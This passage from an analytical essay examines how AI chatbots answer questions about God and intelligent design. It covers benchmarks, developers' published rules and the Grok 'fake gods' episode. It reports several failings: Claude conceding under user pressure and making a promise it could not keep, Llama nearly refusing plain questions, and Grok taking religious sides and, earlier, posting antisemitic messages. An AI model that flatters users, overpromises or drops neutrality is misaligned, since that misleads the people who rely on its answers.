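Supporters of intelligent design had made the complaint about consensus earlier, focusing more on how models describe intelligent design itself. In 2024 Otangelo Grasso, a Brazilian advocate, argued with Anthropic's Claude 3 after it had called intelligent design pseudoscience. Mind Matters' *Chatbot Claude Starts to Grok Intelligent Design…* reproduces part of the exchange. Claude objected, among other things, that natural selection can produce complex systems and that intelligent design is unfalsifiable, meaning no possible evidence could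 count against it. Grasso replied that the theory predicts that the genetic code is a product of intelligence, and that evidence of an unguided origin would refute that prediction. Claude withdrew the blanket label and allowed that some claims of intelligent design "may qualify as a scientific hypothesis".

Grasso had a point about falsifiability, since critics who cite badly designed organs as evidence against a designer are treating design as testable. But his "prediction" mostly restates the theory, and falsifiability alone doesn't make a claim scientific, because astrologers make falsifiable claims too. Claude's first concession was limited and had a reason behind it. When Grasso pressed for more, Claude mostly repeated the concession and apologized again.

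Grasso then asked whether Claude would stop making false claims about intelligent design to other people. Claude promised to be more careful in future, but it couldn't keep that promise because a conversation doesn't change the model other people use. Mind Matters doubted the lesson would last, but thought Claude was finding better websites during the conversation. Claude couldn't search the web in 2024, and the new material came from Grasso.

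William Dembski, a mathematician and leading proponent of intelligent design, compared how ChatGPT treated that theory with how it treated SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He described his tests, from 2023 and 2024, in *Can AI Accurately Portray Intelligent Design?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Intelligent Design the Future. He first got ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to explain why SETI is testable even though it has found nothing. Then he asked about intelligent design, which he thinks uses the same reasoning to detect a mind behind a signal. ChatGPT didn't rule out that intelligent design is testable, but Dembski found it "miserly" compared with its response on SETI.

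This is a better test than Smith's because it checks whether the model treats like cases alike, but these cases may not be alike. SETI researchers look for the kind of radio signals that known technology produces, sent by physical beings with transmitters. The Natural Historian points out that people recognise arrowheads and iPhones as designed because they know how humans make things, and nobody has comparable experience of a divine designer at work. ChatGPT's unequal treatment could reflect that difference, or it could echo hostile sources.

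Dembski also asked ChatGPT to explain the origin of life, rejected each natural proposal, and asked whether there was anything else. It kept offering natural scenarios, mentioned creation only when he asked about religious possibilities, and discussed intelligent design only after he named it. He thinks the default follows the "Wikipedia line" but that users can get a sympathetic account by asking for one, since the models were trained on his side's work too. He also warned that a user can lead a chatbot as a lawyer leads a witness, and even make it look foolish. He was speaking three days after Smith's first Grok video appeared.

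### A Christian marking scheme

Unlike these tests, The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark*, from September 2025, measured how chatbots answer a plain question about God. The testers gave seven AI systems seven questions from popular Google searches, including "Who is Jesus?", "Is the Bible reliable?" and "Does God exist?". They used free versions, added no context and tried to keep chat history from influencing the replies. Seven Christian scholars, including theologians and biblical specialists, graded the answers by hand out of 100. A score of 65 or more meant that an answer broadly reflected the Nicene Creed, the fourth-century statement of belief that most churches share. A score of 80 or more meant that it reflected the Protestant emphases of The Gospel Coalition's founding documents.

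The scores, as Graham reports in *AI Christian Benchmark*, were:

| System | "Does God exist?" | All seven questions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 65 | 64 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 63 | 64 |
| Grok 4 | 61 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 61 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 54 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 59 |
| Llama 3.7 | 26 | 40 |

Only Perplexity reached 65 on God's existence, and no chatbot reached 65 overall. Llama came last because it nearly refused to answer, usually calling the matter "deeply personal and philosophical" and asking what the user thought.

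The Nicene Creed begins by affirming belief in one God. A pluralist answer can describe that belief accurately and still fall short of the standard, because it doesn't affirm the belief and includes the views of people who reject it. An atheist marking scheme that required "no" would mark down the same answer. So a low score shows that an answer isn't Christian, but not that it is secular. The average was about 54 on "Does God exist?" but 66 on "What is the gospel?". The second question is about what Christians teach, so a chatbot can answer it fully without taking a side.

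The Gospel Coalition classed two systems as guiding readers towards Christianity, three as guiding them away and two as giving "all sides". Later slides on the G20 Interfaith Forum site list two as guiding towards, two as guiding away and three as pluralist. Graders evidently draw the line between pluralism and leading people away from faith in different places.

One result does look like a fault by anyone's standard. Asked whether Jesus was a real person, Llama usually called his historicity "a topic of ongoing debate among scholars and historians", but nearly all historians of the period accept that he existed. Christians would have preferred an answer that followed this consensus.

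The Gospel Coalition blames the differences on "alignment", the tuning developers use to shape a model's behaviour, and says no other theory accounts for them. It argues that the systems share nearly identical technology and training text, and that it is mathematically improbable for a model to open most of its answers with the same sentence. But a model that picks among likely words will often begin its answers to the same question in the same way, even if nobody wrote the sentence for it. Developers also don't use identical training text, and Perplexity searches the web and draws on other companies' models. Tuning probably explains much of the hedging, but that doesn't show that the developers set out to hedge about Christianity in particular.

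The explanation is also too flexible. In Religion Unplugged's *Human Influence Can Shape AI Responses to Theological Questions*, Michael Graham, who led the project, suggests that DeepSeek did well because its alignment team was less developed, and that Chinese government guardrails hurt its weaker answers. The full report also raises the possibility of censorship on "Does God exist?", where DeepSeek came second. The Gospel Coalition acknowledges that seven questions are few and that hand grading limited the sample. The tested models also date from 2025 and have newer successors.

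### Advice that leaves religion out

The AllFaith Benchmark tests whether models leave religion out of their answers. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about matters such as grief, forgiveness and addiction to 27 models. An answer only had to name a faith, a practice such as prayer or a figure such as a rabbi to earn full marks, yet the average score was 0.084 out of 1. They also asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect religion in an answer, and the typical response was "maybe". The gap is partly due to the design, because they chose the 150 questions with the greatest mismatch from an initial 343. One of these was "How old is the universe?", and most people would accept 13.8 billion years as a complete answer. The marking is also imperfect, since one sample answer scored as silent on religion suggests seeing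 a "spiritual advisor". Still, such low scores on such an easy test are good evidence that models seldom bring religion up unasked. Wingate and colleagues suspect that this comes from training that favours therapeutic or procedural advice, and don't interpret it as anti-religious bias.

A companion study of religious conversion fits the charge of secularism less well. Deseret News reports that the researchers analysed 3,640 responses from 20 models and found that nearly every model favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. Overall, the models leaned against agnosticism and atheism. A model can leave religion out of marriage advice and still steer someone who asks about changing faith away from unbelief.

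## What the developers' rules tell a model to say

The Gospel Coalition blames chatbots' answers about God on how developers tune the models. Outsiders can check part of this claim, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each publish some of the rules they want their models to follow. OpenAI's rules are long and include worked examples.

### Where God fits in OpenAI's rules

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Users and developers can't override the rules at the top, which mostly concern serious harm. Many of the other rules are defaults, which apply unless a user or developer asks for something else. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) made "Assume an objective point of view" one of these defaults.

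Objectivity requires different things for different questions. A model asked whether the Earth is flat should favour the position with the strongest scientific support. When asked whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. On any topic with several perspectives, it should give the strongest arguments for each, with space in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support".

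"Does God exist?" doesn't fit easily into this scheme, and none of the worked examples under the objectivity rule is about God. The question looks factual because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's values, but no scientific finding settles it. A model that treats it as a topic with several perspectives will give the pluralist answer. An atheist who thinks the evidence is as one-sided as the evidence for a round Earth could call that false neutrality, which OpenAI also tells its models to avoid, and so could a creationist who thinks only a fool denies God. The rule about proportion doesn't help much. Most people in the world believe in a god, so acceptance favours theism, but the two sides disagree about which view the evidence supports.

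The closest example is OpenAI's rule for the question "Are you conscious?" OpenAI wants the model to explain that people still debate the matter, and counts both a flat yes and a flat no as violations. ChatGPT's usual answer about God follows the same pattern, though OpenAI wrote this rule only for questions about the model itself.

A developer may prescribe hedged wording even for a question it considers settled. OpenAI also gives an approved answer to "Is the tooth fairy real?", which begins with the fact that some people believe in her and some don't. The answer is hedged because a child may be asking or listening.

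Another example relates to the complaint that chatbots leave religion out. A user whose father died last year writes that friends seem tired of hearing about it. The approved reply suggests a support group, a therapist, a journal, or planting a tree in the father's memory, but doesn't mention prayer, clergy or a congregation. The user hadn't mentioned religion, and nothing in the example forbids the model from bringing it up. But a model trained to imitate this reply would do badly on the AllFaith Benchmark. The example also fits what Wingate and colleagues suspect, that training favours therapeutic advice.

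The objectivity default is older than the October 2025 version. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists it among the user-level rules of the early-2025 version, so it probably applied when O'Connor recorded his contingency conversation. His 2023 modal conversation came before OpenAI published any Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for teenage users in December 2025 and clarified in August 2026 how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". The notes on those two updates mention no change to the objectivity default.

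### What a user may change

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that only an explicit instruction can override a default such as objectivity, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A user who wants a one-sided case for God can ask for it. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." and the approved reply argues for taxes.

Developers who build products on OpenAI's models have similar freedom. They may have the model answer as an opponent of affirmative action, so the developer of a Bible-study app could presumably have it answer as an evangelical. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI has promised never to intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity. That promise is relevant to suspicions of a hidden secular instruction, although outsiders can't easily verify that OpenAI keeps it.

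Applied to replies that apologists and their critics have published, the October 2025 rules give these results:

| ChatGPT's reply | Relevant rule | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| A survey of what believers, atheists and agnostics hold | Objective point of view | Yes |
| Questions to Ruslan in the role of a sceptical atheist | Role-play on request | Yes |
| "Christianity", in one word, to Pokluda | Keep to the requested format | Probably |
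| "No", to Boissonneault's forced choice | Keep to the requested format | Probably |
| The evidence "overwhelmingly supports" the resurrection | Objectivity; express uncertainty | No |
| A necessary being exists if O'Connor's premises are true | Avoid errors of reasoning | Yes, if the argument is valid |
| God's existence is a fact | Objectivity; express uncertainty | No, if it rests on disputed premises |

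The forced answers only "probably" comply with the rules because OpenAI also wants a model to remind the user, when it takes a side under pressure, that its reply may not reflect the developer's view. In the approved example, the user says that the model has to pick a side, and the model flips an imaginary coin that lands on "YES". A reply like that would comply with the rules but have no value as evidence.

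Under the rule against sycophancy, a model shouldn't change its stance "solely to agree with the user", but it can change it for a good reason. So ChatGPT could accept a conclusion that followed from O'Connor's premises, as long as it made clear that the conclusion depended on them. But O'Connor asked for facts only, not for an argument for theism, and that was if anything a request for more objectivity. ChatGPT presented a disputed view about infinite regress as a fact, which broke the rule on uncertainty whether or not the view is true.

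OpenAI also gives a model's earlier messages no authority as instructions, so ChatGPT did not have to stand by its concessions about the microphone. Its final reply could have raised the question of whether the same principle holds for the whole universe, though the earlier concessions made agreement more likely.

### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from the model. It compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should speak plainly even if some people dislike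 the answer.

On most views, God's existence belongs in the first group and the age of the Earth in the second. A Claude that followed these rules would therefore disappoint Smith on the age of the Earth but decline to take a side on God's existence. Anthropic also allows Claude to acknowledge that it has a view while declining to share it. In some of OpenAI's approved replies to political questions, the model denies having opinions.

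xAI has released the text of Grok's system prompts since May 2025. Early versions for Grok's account on X told it to be extremely sceptical, not to defer blindly to mainstream authority, and to keep to truth-seeking and neutrality. Scepticism of authority suits Smith's complaint about consensus science. Neutrality would seem to rule out endorsing one religion, unless the model treats the endorsement as a finding of fact.

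### From a rule to a reply

A reply that matches a rule may have some other cause. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning it describes the behaviour the company wants and leaves open how training produces it. The document is usually up to three months ahead of what the models do. OpenAI says this gap arises because training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. Training also can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong ones elsewhere.

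Another reason for caution is that the written rule may partly describe behaviour the models already had. The Humanist's writers got relativist answers about the Bible from ChatGPT in late 2023, before OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024. OpenAI may have had internal rules earlier, but raters who preferred tactful answers could have led the model to give the same kind of answers without any rules.

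To show that an instruction caused a reply, someone has to change the instruction, hold everything else fixed and compare the results. xAI reported doing roughly this in July 2025, after Grok's account on X had posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. The company apologised and said that a code update had exposed Grok to outdated instructions for 16 hours. It said it had then removed parts of the prompt to find the lines responsible. One was an instruction to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply. xAI said this had led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread even when they were hateful.

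Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a chatbot's answer to "Does God exist?", though a developer could easily run one. The Gospel Coalition's claim that alignment explains the differences between chatbots therefore remains a plausible hypothesis.

### Grok and the "fake gods"

On 1 October 2026 an X user gave Grok a picture of 40 religious figures and asked it to "remove the fake gods". *Look*, a report by the conservative site The Western Journal, identifies figures resembling Zeus, Thor, Confucius and Muhammad, with Satan just behind Jesus. Grok returned a picture of Jesus alone and wrote "Done." The Western Journal cheered the result but acknowledged that Confucius, Muhammad and the Buddha never claimed to be gods. On a literal reading of the request, they should have stayed in the picture.

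Some users replied that Grok would have kept any god placed in the centre. Townhall, which was delighted with the picture, called this "a fair enough point". It is a good objection, because a request to remove the fake gods suggests that something should remain, and the main figure is the obvious candidate. It would be easy to test by putting Vishnu or Zeus in the centre and repeating the request many times, but Townhall doesn't report that anyone did.

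The follow-up replies are harder to explain by the picture's layout. Asked why Jesus was still there, Grok answered that he "did not qualify" as a fake god and cited "strong contemporary attestation", Christianity Daily reports. But in another reply Grok noted that no source from Jesus's lifetime names him, which is normal for someone outside the elite, and that the written evidence begins with Paul around AD 50. That is still good evidence that Jesus existed, and Grok was more accurate here than the Llama model that had called his existence a matter of debate. But evidence that Jesus existed doesn't show that he was a god, and Muhammad was no longer in the picture even though Grok also called him a historical figure.

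Grok's claims then became stronger. It told one user, "Facts check out. Jesus is King." When another asked whose king, it answered that Jesus is king "over all creation". A third user asked a question based on Romans 10:9, which promises salvation to those who confess Jesus as Lord and believe that God raised him from the dead. Grok answered "Yes", affirming that Jesus is the Son of God and rose from the dead, and cited the Bible and historical evidence for the empty tomb.

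The commentator Chad Felix Greene asked whether this made Grok a Christian. Grok said no, because it had "no personal faith, soul, or capacity for religious commitment". The two answers are less contradictory than they look, because Christian theologians have long separated assent, accepting that a claim is true, from trust in God, and Grok had offered only something like assent. But the user had asked what Grok believes, and the plain "Yes" left the distinction unclear until Greene asked about it.

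Greene also asked about Islam. Grok declined to affirm Muhammad's Night Journey to Jerusalem and ascent to heaven, because the story rests on Islamic texts without outside corroboration. Townhall quotes Grok's explanation that it judges claims "solely by historical evidence", and that the resurrection is supported by early Christian texts and the Roman-era historians Tacitus and Josephus. But in Grok's own earlier summary, Tacitus records the execution of Jesus and Josephus mentions his brother. Neither passage corroborates the resurrection, so the claim that it happened also rests on believers' writings.

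An apologist can reply that Paul lists many witnesses to the risen Jesus, whereas the Night Journey was one man's experience. The testimony does differ in that way, but Grok drew a different distinction, and historical testimony alone could hardly establish that someone is the Son of God.

If ChatGPT had written these replies, they would have violated OpenAI's objectivity default, since the quoted questions didn't ask for a Christian point of view. Whether they violated xAI's rules depends on what Grok's prompt contained in October 2026. The instruction that xAI blamed in July 2025 could explain the replies, because many of the people replying were enthusiastic Christians and Grok's language came to resemble theirs. But xAI said it had removed that instruction, and Grok didn't change its position when Greene challenged it. Grok may have been staying consistent with its own earlier replies,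 which were probably part of the text it was continuing.

Neither Townhall nor Christianity Daily reports any explanation from xAI. The user's original post drew millions of views before it was deleted from X, and neither outlet says why.

In a 3 October X post quoted by Townhall, Sam Altman wrote that he was "very uncomfortable" with people treating AI models as religious authorities or letting them replace their own judgment. He called this "a real safety issue". Townhall's writer suspected that Grok's affirmation of Christianity had partly offended Altman, but agreed that Christians shouldn't let AI do their thinking for them.

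Altman named no one, and Grok wasn't the only possible target. Relevant points out that four days earlier, The New York Times had reported that Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah had met religious leaders to discuss whether Claude might be conscious. Olah had also raised the idea of models going to something like Catholic confession. Altman competes with the makers of Grok and Claude, but his worry about people surrendering their judgment would also apply to ChatGPT's users.

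### Answering from each tradition's consensus

The Gospel Coalition has proposed a different rule to developers, under which a model would answer religious questions according to the consensus of each tradition's adherents. This works well when the question is about one religion's teaching. A user who asks what the Trinity is would get the account most Christians would recognise, without a sceptic's commentary. The rule protects other faiths equally. Grok would have had to explain what Muslims believe about the Night Journey instead of marking the story down for lack of outside evidence.

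"Who is Jesus?" is already more difficult, because Muslims honour him as a prophet and deny that he is divine. "Does God exist?" belongs to no single tradition, so a developer would first have to decide whose consensus counts:

- If every tradition counts, the model has to report that Christians, Muslims and Jews say yes, that many Buddhists recognise no creator, and that atheists say no. This is the pluralist answer again.
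- If the user's own tradition counts, a Christian gets "yes" and an atheist gets "no". That conflicts with OpenAI's rule that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user puts the question.
- If the majority of humanity counts, the answer is "yes", but the same method would let a large religion overrule a small one on every point where they disagree.
- If experts count, the result depends on which experts. Surveys have found that most academic philosophers lean towards atheism, while most specialists in the philosophy of religion lean towards theism.

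A developer could still adopt the proposal for questions about what a religion teaches, where chatbots already did better in The Gospel Coalition's own test.
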